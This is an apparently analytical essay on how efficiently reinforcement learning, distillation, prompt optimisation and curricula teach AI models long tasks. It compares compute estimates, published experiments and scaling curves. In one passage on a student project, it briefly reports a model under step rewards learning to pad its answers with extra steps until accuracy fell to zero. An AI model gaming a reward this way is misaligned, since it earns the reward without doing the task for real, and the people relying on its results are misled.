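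Having a teacher as large as the hypothetical model read each attempt raises the compute from 8N to 10N FLOP per token. Thinking Machines says only that the information grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If each token's score carries a tenth of a bit, a single million-token attempt supplies 100,000 bits, nearly as much as all 160,000 pass-or-fail results in the hypothetical run. Next-token prediction's advantage in information per FLOP then falls from a factor of 4.9 million to 50. The tenth of a bit is arbitrary, but even at a thousandth of a bit the advantage would be only a factor of 5,000. The teacher can also score an unfinished attempt, so training doesn't have to wait for the end of a long episode.

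### The 50 to 100 times speed-up

Thinking Machines reports that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths problems by reinforcement learning, using a rank-128 adapter, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The student reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Fewer updates account for a factor of 7 to 10 in the compute saving. The rest comes from shorter attempts and smaller batches, which distillation can use because its updates are less noisy and it can score unfinished attempts.

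This comparison leaves out the cost of making the teacher. A developer without one would have to pay for the whole reinforcement learning run, plus another 1% or 2% to distil it. The experiment therefore measures only the cost of transferring a skill that another model already has. Thinking Machines Lab interprets the result similarly, saying that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, while distillation copies only the final strategy. For long tasks, a developer might therefore pay for the search once and then distil the skill into other models at low cost.

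The saving was smaller with a separately trained teacher. Starting from a student that scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, distillation reached 70% in about 150 updates. Thinking Machines estimates that supervised training would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times if the developer also had to generate the teacher's solutions. Both estimates extrapolate the supervised results from 400,000 problems to 2 million. The Qwen team compared distillation with reinforcement learning directly. On the same test, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800.

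With distillation, a student can also keep learning from a problem after the answer stops being informative. In another experiment, a student trained on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single calculus problem roughly matched its teacher on AIME. But the teacher must already have the skill, and the student must sometimes produce the kind of text the teacher would, because the teacher scores only tokens the student wrote.

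### Distillation over many turns

In agent tasks, an early mistake can also lead the student into situations the teacher would rarely reach. *TCOD* (2026) found that the teacher gave the student's tokens lower and lower probabilities as turns accumulated, and concluded that the teacher's scores became unreliable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) found the same drift and reported that longer training did not remove it.

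*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) found that in customer-service tasks, the teacher assigned lower probabilities to the student's tokens after a wrong action, whatever the turn number, so length itself may not be the cause. These low scores may be correct, since a student following a bad plan should get low scores. But a teacher that would never have made the mistake may not accurately score attempts to recover from it.

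If the scores are reliable only up to the first serious mistake, longer episodes add little reliable feedback. With a 5% chance of such a mistake at each step, the reliable part averages about 20 steps, whether the episode has 100 steps or 1,000. *TCOD* starts with short attempts and gradually lengthens them, and the curriculum method has the teacher take some of the turns early in training. Both keep the student closer to situations the teacher can judge.

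### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no stronger model. After an attempt, the trainer shows the same model some feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution, and asks for the probabilities of the original tokens again. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO and use the advantage

Aₜ = log π(tokenₜ | task, feedback, earlier tokens) − log π(tokenₜ | task, earlier tokens)

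Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, the model's function includes n, and the feedback is to leave n out. Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the tokens that put n in the range, and the function's other tokens have advantages near zero.

The researchers tested SDPO on 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, where failed attempts returned feedback such as the line that crashed and the input that caused the crash. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 27.9% before training. SDPO raised its score to 48.8% and GRPO raised it to 41.2%, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Each attempt was a single answer from a model with a context of 40,000 tokens. The researchers left agent tasks to future work.

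A variant of SDPO averaged all of an attempt's token scores into one number, which removed the token-level credit assignment but kept the information from the feedback. It still beat GRPO, but by less than full SDPO did, so part of the gain comes from the extra information about the attempt and part from identifying which tokens to change. The benefit grew with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, presumably because it was worse at using the feedback to find its mistakes.

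*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to agents that deal with customers or shop on a simulated website. In its method, HINT, the model reads its finished attempt and writes a short diagnosis of each turn. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, then scores each turn given only that turn's diagnosis, the immediate response and the final result. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's success rates in percent.

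| Training | Customer service | Shopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.2 | 21.8 |
| Teacher sees a full successful attempt | 22.5 | 17.4 |
| Teacher sees the environment's immediate response | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| Model imitates the corrected actions in the diagnoses | 29.1 | 46.7 |
| Diagnoses become one reward per turn | 31.4 | 60.1 |
| GRPO, eight attempts per task | 33.2 | 65.0 |
| HINT, one attempt per task | 34.9 | 68.8 |

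Showing the teacher a complete solution made the agent perform worse than it did without training. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the teacher rewarding actions that matched the solution, even when those actions made no sense in the agent's situation. About a third of the diagnoses were wrong or empty. These do less harm in HINT than in imitation, because a bad diagnosis in HINT only shifts some probabilities on one turn, whereas imitation trains the model to repeat the bad advice.

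HINT used an eighth as many attempts as GRPO but still took about half as many GPU-hours (4.9 compared with 9.6), because it also writes the diagnoses and scores every turn. The attempts were short, averaging at most about 14 turns, each with up to 512 generated tokens. In a million-token episode with 100 turns, scoring each turn separately could require reading 50 million tokens of history. Unless the trainer can reuse earlier processing, that takes over 12 times as much compute as the original episode.

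Scoring tokens one at a time also has a theoretical weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that existing self-distillation methods do not guarantee a higher reward, and that their updates can miss the delayed consequences of early decisions. For example, an agent may choose an unsuitable database and then write sensible code for the next 50 steps. The paper proposes an update that takes later tokens into account.

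Other versions differ mainly in how they use the feedback. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) keeps a running playbook of lessons from failures and shows it to the teacher. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model try again after reading the feedback, then trains it so that its first attempts resemble the revised ones.

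At least one company, the coding-agent maker Cursor, uses self-distillation on much longer attempts. It says that training attempts for its Composer 2.5 model can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Pulse 2.0's news article *Cursor*, when the model calls a tool that does not exist, for instance, the trainer inserts a list of the available tools at that point and uses the model's probabilities with the list in view as the target. This corrects a local mistake without having to judge the whole attempt.

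### Revising the instructions

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and improve its prompt, the written instructions it receives before each task. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. It runs the current prompt on a few tasks, and a language model reads the attempts and any written feedback, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from the prompts in the pool that have the best score on at least one task, so that the search does not keep refining a single idea.

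The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO using an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each type of task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
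| Protecting private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GRPO lowered the score on that task, so the comparison is with a failed training run. Averaged over the six tasks, GEPA's full budget was about a sixth of GRPO's. On AIME, GRPO scored six points higher, perhaps because instructions cannot make a model much more reliable at long calculations.

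Revising a prompt also avoids the 6N FLOP per token that training requires. If the hypothetical model needed GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts, generating them would take 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 160 times less than the hypothetical run. Later versions may need fewer attempts. *ROMA* (2026) describes a variant that converged after 150 evaluations, compared with 560 for the original. But agent tasks can need more. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) gave each method 5,000 attempts per website so that all could reach their best success rate.

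A prompt can also fit its training tasks too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA to revise a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which raised the pass rate from 62.5% to 70.8%. After they added new tasks, the revised prompt scored 54.5% on the enlarged set, below the original prompt's 56.8%. A second round of revision that included the new tasks raised the score to 72.7%.

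The reported pass rates are consistent with only 12 tasks at first and 22 later, with two attempts at each. If so, the drop below the original prompt's score is one attempt out of 44. Wang and colleagues also work for the company whose method did best in the comparison. The prompt's text is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195, mostly with lessons about particular tasks. At 15 tokens per line and 3 bits per token, 195 lines hold about 9,000 bits, slightly more than the largest compressed update that Zhu and colleagues measured. A prompt's failure to teach general skills is therefore probably not due to lack of room.

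### Predicting the environment and relabelling failures

A developer can add a second objective to the policy gradient by also training the model to predict the text each command returns, as in pre-training. If an agent reads 100,000 tokens of new output in an episode and each carries one bit, the episode supplies 100,000 bits whether the agent succeeds or fails. This adds little compute because the model has to process those tokens anyway. But many of the bits will concern details such as timestamps and file names, and a model that can predict what a command will do still has to learn which command to choose.

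*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) describes hindsight relabelling, which treats a failed attempt as a success at a different goal. Suppose a robot arm has to put a block on a particular one of 1,000 marked spots and puts it on the wrong one. If its chance of success was one in 1,000, learning only that it failed gives 0.0014 bits. Recording where the block landed gives about 10 bits and makes the attempt a correct example of how to reach that spot. Hübotter and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which keeps the goal and looks for the mistake in the failed attempt.

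Relabelling works well when learning to reach one goal helps with reaching others. It is harder to apply to a long programming job. A program that fails its tests still does something, but somebody has to describe what it does before that can become the new goal, and the new goal may be much easier than the original or useless.

### Does a denser reward need a larger adapter?

If token-level scores really teach more bits, a model might need a larger adapter to store them. The adapter rank needed to match full training should then be lowest with outcome rewards, higher with step rewards and highest with token scores. Gernitis tested this prediction in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project for a 2026 Stanford course. The project trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems with each reward, using five adapter ranks and full training, with three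 runs of each. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

| Reward | Rank-1 adapter | Full training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Step (best score during training) | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Token | 42.7 | 42.0 |

The predicted ordering did not appear. A rank-1 adapter matched full training with every reward, within the roughly five-point uncertainty of a 100-problem test. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the prediction, but the runs were probably too short to test it. Each used only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or up to about 2.5 million tokens. By the project's own rough figures, a rank-1 adapter can hold between 340,000 and 3.4 million bits. To fill it, token scores would have to carry an average of 0.14 useful bits each at the low estimate, or 1.4 at the high one.

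In the project, token scores supplied the most information but produced the smallest gain. The teacher's answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, twice the limit on the student's, so the student was partly learning a style that it had no room to use. Step rewards eventually did worse because the model learned to add steps until it had no space left for an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero.

### Where the extra information comes from

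In on-policy distillation, the information comes from the teacher. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to use as a teacher, so this source of information is unavailable for tasks beyond current ability. Distillation could still combine skills that several models learned in separate runs, and some long tasks may need only that combination.

Reference answers are available for more tasks, since people can do many multi-hour tasks that models cannot, but there are none for work that nobody has finished. Each answer also takes a person hours to write, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that simply showing the teacher a full solution can do harm.

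The environment responds however hard the task is. Hübotter and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can learn from those responses before it has ever succeeded, which is important for very long tasks. They chose nine contest problems that the model almost never solved and trained it on each one separately, using feedback from its failures. It found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training.

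Another of their experiments suggests that much of self-distillation's advantage depends on the model's earlier correct solutions, which it lacks for any task it has never passed. With only the environment's output as feedback, accuracy on the full set of contest problems reached 39.9%, about the same as GRPO. With the model's own correct solutions as feedback it reached 42.6%, and with both, 48.3%.

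Contest programs also fail within seconds, usually with an error that shows where the fault is. In a task that takes many hours, the environment may report a missing file immediately but give no sign that the agent chose the wrong experiment until the results come in, if at all. Environment feedback is therefore still available on tasks the model can't yet do, but it will probably teach the model to fix local errors much sooner than it teaches it to plan better.

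## Replacing long episodes with shorter ones

A developer may not need many long episodes if a model can learn long tasks mostly from short ones. Ord's essay for Oxford AIGI cites METR's measurements as evidence that developers are training on longer and longer tasks. But METR measures what finished models can do, and a model may complete tasks much longer than any it trained on.

METR's explanation of the trend is consistent with this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the trend mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, and better logical reasoning and tool use, all of which a model can practise on short tasks. According to the forum post *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, models probably train on more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to make and a fixed budget covers more of them. But the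 post offers this as a reason why models do worse on long tasks, so any transfer is incomplete.

### How much compute it saves

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model makes 90% of the episodes a tenth as long. The run then has 144,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens and 16,000 of a million, for a total of 30.4 billion tokens instead of 160 billion. This cuts compute by 81%, from 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. The cut is 88% if every episode is one unbroken context with full attention. The 16,000 long episodes still account for more than half the tokens, so shortening the others further would save little.

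Wall-clock time may not fall at all if every batch still includes a few long episodes. Keeping the long episodes for the end of training avoids this.

The developer may also need more episodes. A short episode takes a tenth of the compute, so it is worth using only if it teaches the model at least a tenth as much about the long task. Its reward may carry less information. If the short tasks are tenths of the original ones, the model passes them about 87% of the time, and the average information in the reward falls from 0.81 bits to 0.56, so harder short tasks would be a better choice. If the model almost never passes the long task, however, short tasks give more information per episode, because the reward from the full task carries almost none.

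### Chains of school maths problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on short tasks transfers to longer ones. They joined school maths problems from GSM8K into chains, with each answer supplying a number in the next problem, and rewarded only the final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a curriculum of single problems, then pairs, and so on up to chains of five, with 200 updates at each length. The table shows the percentage of test chains solved at each length.

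| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| All five lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Curriculum up to two | 85.9 | 56.2 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
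| Curriculum up to three | 84.9 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Training on pairs of problems helped the model solve longer chains, whereas training on single problems barely helped. The model trained on at most two problems at a time solved 6.3% of chains of five, up from 3.6%, and adding chains of three to the training raised this to 8.6%. Success rates on chains longer than those used in training were still low. The percentages for chains of eight are consistent with a test set of about 400 chains, so 2.2% would be about nine correct answers.

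Training only on chains of five made the model worse at them, which is expected when so few attempts earn a reward. The mixed run is harder to explain, because the model's score on pairs fell from 35.1% to 12.7% even though a fifth of the training chains were pairs. Something other than the order of lengths probably went wrong, so this run is weak evidence against mixing lengths. In Wu and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests worked far better than training on hard requests alone.

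Single problems may fail to transfer because chains need an additional skill. If errors were independent, a model that solves 82.8% of single problems would solve 68.5% of pairs, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues therefore write the chance that everything is still correct after problem j as

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

where p is the model's reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at what the chain adds at that point, such as keeping track of earlier answers. Dividing the score on pairs by the score on single problems gives p × σ₂. It was 42% before training, 43% after training on single problems and 68% after the full curriculum.

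The researchers also prove that, in this theoretical model, a curriculum reduces the number of attempts needed from exponential in the number of stages to polynomial. The proof assumes that the developer moves on to a longer chain only when the model being trained has almost mastered the newest stage. To pass a 30-stage task half the time, for instance, it would have to pass each stage 97.7% of the time. The experiment moved on after 200 updates regardless of the score, and even after the whole curriculum, each added problem, up to the fifth, cut the success rate by roughly a third to a half. The experiment therefore supports using a curriculum but does not confirm the predicted scaling.

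In another experiment, the researchers kept the total number of training problems fixed, used more short chains and fewer long ones, and trained at each length until accuracy stopped improving. A mild shift towards short chains gave about the same accuracy and reduced the need for long training data, which is expensive to create. But it used more training tokens overall, so it did not save compute. The 81% saving in the hypothetical run depends on the number of episodes staying the same, and in this experiment the model needed more practice.

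Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problems. The curriculum raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 5.1% to 10.5%, while ordinary training on GSM8K raised it to 6.9%. On LongBench-v2, which tests understanding of long documents, the score rose from 35.0% to 37.9%.

Transfer in agent tasks appears less dependable. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on 8,000 coding tasks. Training with ordinary outcome rewards barely improved the models on some long-context tasks unlike those in training, and made them worse at others. Replacing 1,000 of the coding tasks with pairs of contrasting agent records gave better results on all five long-horizon benchmarks. The content of short examples may therefore matter as much as their number.

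### Starting partway through a task

A developer can also save a long task at several points and start episodes from there. On the ten-stage task that the model completes once in 1,024 attempts, it succeeds half the time if it starts at the last stage. Once it passes that stage 90% of the time, the developer moves the start back by one stage, which lowers the pass rate to 45%. If the model reaches 90% on each stage before the start moves back again, the pass rate never falls below 19%, even for the whole task.

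A model that almost never reaches the last stage cannot supply many saved states from it. If the states come from a person or a stronger model, the trained model learns to finish work that began well, but not necessarily to recover from its own bad start. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, starting some attempts partway through a reference solution helped only slightly on the hardest maths problems.

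If a time limit cuts episodes short, the model practises the beginning of the task repeatedly and seldom reaches the end, so it has to learn about the later stages in some other way.

### KLong

KLong, the 106-billion-parameter agent that reproduces research papers, learned the later stages by imitation. Liu and colleagues collected papers from leading machine-learning conferences and had a model use each paper and its official code to write a grading rubric. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced thousands of demonstrations, and the researchers kept the good ones.

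Many demonstrations were too long for KLong's context, so the researchers split them into overlapping pieces. Each piece starts with the task description and the agent's reading of the paper, followed by a stretch of the attempt. This lets the model learn what to do in the tenth hour of an attempt without processing all of the previous nine.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, raising the time limit from two hours to four and then six. They split these attempts in the same way, and a judge model graded the unfinished code against the rubric. To keep machines busy during grading, they started the next round's attempts early and carried unfinished ones over. The table gives average scores on PaperBench, a test of reproducing 20 papers.

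| Training so far | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| General imitation | 38.6 |
| Adding split demonstrations | 55.9 |
| Adding reinforcement learning, two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Raising the limit to four hours | 58.7 |
| Raising the limit to six hours | 62.6 |

Split demonstrations account for 17.3 of the 24 points gained, and reinforcement learning for 6.7. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning without the split demonstrations, so the table cannot show how well it would have worked alone.

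The demonstrations also taught the model to keep working. Its average attempt grew from 115 turns to 733, and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. Even the six-hour limit was therefore shorter than the average attempt before reinforcement learning, yet training under it still improved the score. This is some evidence that training on cut-off episodes can improve performance on longer ones. It is unclear whether raising the limit helped, because each higher limit came with additional training. The first two gains, about 1.4 points each, could also easily be due to chance, since the test had only 20 papers.

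Grading the pieces separately may bias training against the early ones. Each piece's advantage is its score minus the average over all pieces from all attempts at the task. If the judge grades the code as it stands at the end of each piece, as the formula suggests, early pieces score low because less code exists. For example, if every attempt scores 10, 30 and 50 after its three pieces, the average is 30, so the first piece gets an advantage of −20 even when the agent did nothing wrong.

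Reinforcement learning had a small effect on other tasks. KLong repaired 314 of 500 software faults on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before reinforcement learning. It completed 8 of 48 hard command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. In 22 machine-learning competitions, it reached a higher award level than before in five and a lower one in two.

KLong's final score was below the 69.8 of the Claude model that supplied its demonstrations. A developer with no stronger model to copy would need records of people doing long tasks, and these may be scarce. The forum post *long form data bottlenecks might stall ai progress for years* argues that AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses human programmers by March 2027, does not account for the possible lack of training data for months-long projects.

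### What short episodes leave out

A time limit can hide the consequences of an early decision. Suppose an agent reproducing a paper can choose between two program designs. The quick design scores 30 after two hours and 50 after twelve, while the careful design scores 20 after two hours and 70 after twelve. Training with a two-hour limit reinforces the quick design, and adding more two-hour episodes only reinforces it more reliably. A critic trained on some complete attempts could correct this.

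Some failures may appear only in long episodes. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model goes badly off course in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear connection to the context window filling up.

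If a breakdown is equally likely at any moment, a thousand short episodes contain as many breakdowns as one long episode with the same total number of tokens, and the model can learn to avoid the causes. But short episodes will not contain breakdowns that come from small errors building up over millions of tokens.

Managing work over several days may be easier to teach than it sounds, because days can pass without the agent using many tokens. A developer can simulate an experiment, return its results immediately, and tell the agent that two days have passed. A developer can also shrink the context so that the agent has to write notes and resume from them every 10,000 tokens. Exercises like these could teach the routine of handing work over, but they are less likely to teach which details of a particular project will matter a week later.

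Dividing long projects into short tasks might reduce the need for long episodes. A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that once AI can handle tasks of a certain length, a coordinating agent could split any project into pieces of that length. The reader tentatively guessed that most tasks would split into eight-hour pieces. The forum post *are ai time horizons inherently superexponential* suggests that work inside AI companies may be unusually easy to divide.

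However, an agent that can do every part of a project may not know what the parts are. It can write a plan in a short episode, but it may not find out whether the plan was good until it puts the finished parts together.

### Do people need practice at long projects?

Another reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether AI would need month-long training episodes to do month-long work, and expected the cost to be astronomical. People might seem to be a counterexample, since they can complete long projects after doing very few others that long. Commenters debated this under a post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood.

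One commenter argued that people can often handle a larger task than any they have done before, because they learn while doing it. AI systems can try this too, but the commenter thought they learn far too little from each experience for it to work.

Another commenter replied that people who do research projects well have usually done at least a few of similar length. While teaching philosophy as a graduate student, this commenter had seen students who had only written three-paragraph essays struggle with long papers. The commenter accepted that people need only a few examples, but attributed this to how quickly people learn in general, not to anything specific to long tasks.

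Both positions hold that people learn much more than AI does from each example. They differ mainly over how much people can do without any experience of similar length. A third commenter thought reinforcement learning might already be efficient enough if somebody could automate creating suitable tasks.

Each increase in task length may also require less new learning than the last. Kokotajlo, in *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, is drawn to the intuition that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks is inherently harder than going from one-year to ten-year tasks. If so, a model that has learned to manage month-long tasks may need few examples of year-long ones.

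If a person needs five long projects and the hypothetical model needs a thousand times as many, the model needs 5,000 episodes. At 100 million tokens each, these take 4 × 10²³ FLOP by the basic formula, or 2% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. If the model needs a million times as many projects, the total is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok-3. Nobody has measured which factor is closer to the truth. Even with the smaller factor, the developer would have to find 5,000 long projects whose results somebody can check, and each attempt would take about two months at 20 tokens a second.

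## Checking the estimate against measured training

If reinforcement learning is as inefficient as the bit count implies, companies that scale it up should see small returns, and those returns should shrink as training episodes get longer. Progress on long tasks should also slow once reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the training budget. Published training curves and tests of finished models provide a partial check on these predictions.

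### OpenAI's o1 charts

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on the AIME maths competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against inference compute. Inference compute is what the model uses to answer questions, and it rises when the model reasons for longer. Both compute axes were logarithmic and covered a factor of about 100. Ord compared the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). The score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute.

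On a logarithmic axis, a line half as steep needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain in points. Going from 20% to 80% takes two factors of ten in inference compute, so Ord concludes that it takes four in reinforcement learning compute, a 10,000-fold increase. His figure is approximate, since at exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase the factor would be about 4,300.

A later OpenAI chart shows a similar slope. Over the training of o1 and then o3, reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold and the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, which fits his rule that ten times more reinforcement learning has about the same effect as three times more inference. He found the same threefold reduction from o3 to GPT-5, but OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning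 GPT-5 received. Ord assumes another tenfold increase because it would fit the pattern, so this comparison cannot confirm the rule.

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord cites two estimates that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in training compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so its compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match one GPT generation. This comparison with pre-training is the least secure part of the calculation, because one of the two estimates comes from a study of board games.

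Ord thinks the early gains still took little extra compute because companies started from so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning brought o1's total training compute to 1.01 times the pre-training compute, and o3's to 1.1 times, the tenfold increase added only 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase to be possible with relatively little extra compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version from a month later, allowed for a factor of 10 or 100.

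The charts do not test the bit count directly, since they compare reinforcement learning to longer reasoning rather than to next-token prediction. They may also overstate the gains from reinforcement learning. Ord compared two Claude models and attributed most of the reasoning model's improvement to its ability to use answers about 30 times as long. If o1's answers also grew longer during training, some of the gain on the training chart came from extra inference compute.

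### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that letting a model reason for longer often takes less compute than training it further, but doubts the factor of 10,000 because the estimate depends on slopes read from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis. Ord had already partly answered this objection in his paper, using a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers that confirmed the factor of 100. The absolute amounts of compute are still unknown.

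Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can make the line steeper. It cites an experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), where a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If the slope of OpenAI's line doubled, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. The experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it illustrates how much the slope can vary but is not an estimate of OpenAI's progress.

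According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the training cost. Since then, better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns, and much of the effort has gone into subjects other than maths and coding. This is plausible, but Epoch AI had no later training curve from OpenAI to test it with.

Epoch AI's other objection is that the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls quickly. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Training episodes could shrink by the same proportion, which would cut the hypothetical model's million-token episodes to about 120,000 tokens. But developers may use the saving to train on harder tasks, which would keep episodes just as long.

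### Curves fitted to training runs

Khatri and colleagues ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths problems with a model of 8 billion parameters. Each attempt earned +1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. They described the progress of each run with the formula

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, and C is the compute used so far. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

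The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half, excluding the earliest stage, closely predicted the second half. The curve's ceiling was 64.5%. The run made 7,400 updates, and if each used 2,048 attempts, the rewards supplied at most about 15 million bits. With outputs of at most 14,000 tokens, the run used no more than about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP by the basic formula, roughly a tenth of the hypothetical run. Even this unusually large public experiment was therefore small by the standards of leading companies.

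A count of bits per episode would not have predicted some of the biggest improvements, because they did not come from the information in the reward. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although the reward for each attempt was still only pass or fail. A larger model, with 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute, and had a ceiling of 71%.

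The researchers also changed the limit on output length, which comes closer to testing the cost argument. The last column of the table is calculated from their formula.

| Output limit | Ceiling | Steepness (B) | GPU-hours to half the gain | GPU-hours to 90% of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14,000 tokens | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |

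Raising the token limit by a factor of 2.3 multiplied the compute needed for a given share of the gain by about 4.5, but also gave the model a higher ceiling. The curve's steepness barely changed, so the longer limit delayed progress without making each later doubling of compute much less productive. However, the average length may not have risen by the same factor as the limit, and both limits are tiny compared with a million tokens.

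*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) tested how far such curves can predict. It also measured performance outside the training subject, though it was not a larger study. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 updates of 8,192 attempts each, then fitted both the S-shaped formula and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and coding levelled off and fell increasingly below it.

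Predictions were reliable for maths but less so for coding and planning. A straight stretch on a chart like o1's is therefore little help in judging how close the ceiling is. Ord's factor of 1,000,000 also extends the trend much further than the factor of two that these researchers tested.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute. It also cites Hilton and colleagues' finding that scores are hard to predict because they need not improve smoothly. A developer may therefore know how to set up a larger run without knowing how well the model will score.

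Leading companies publish less detail. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reports that the model's success rate on its training tasks rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, and that it also improved smoothly on tasks kept out of training. Meta gives no absolute amount of compute, and the number of updates doesn't show whether the compute per update rose.

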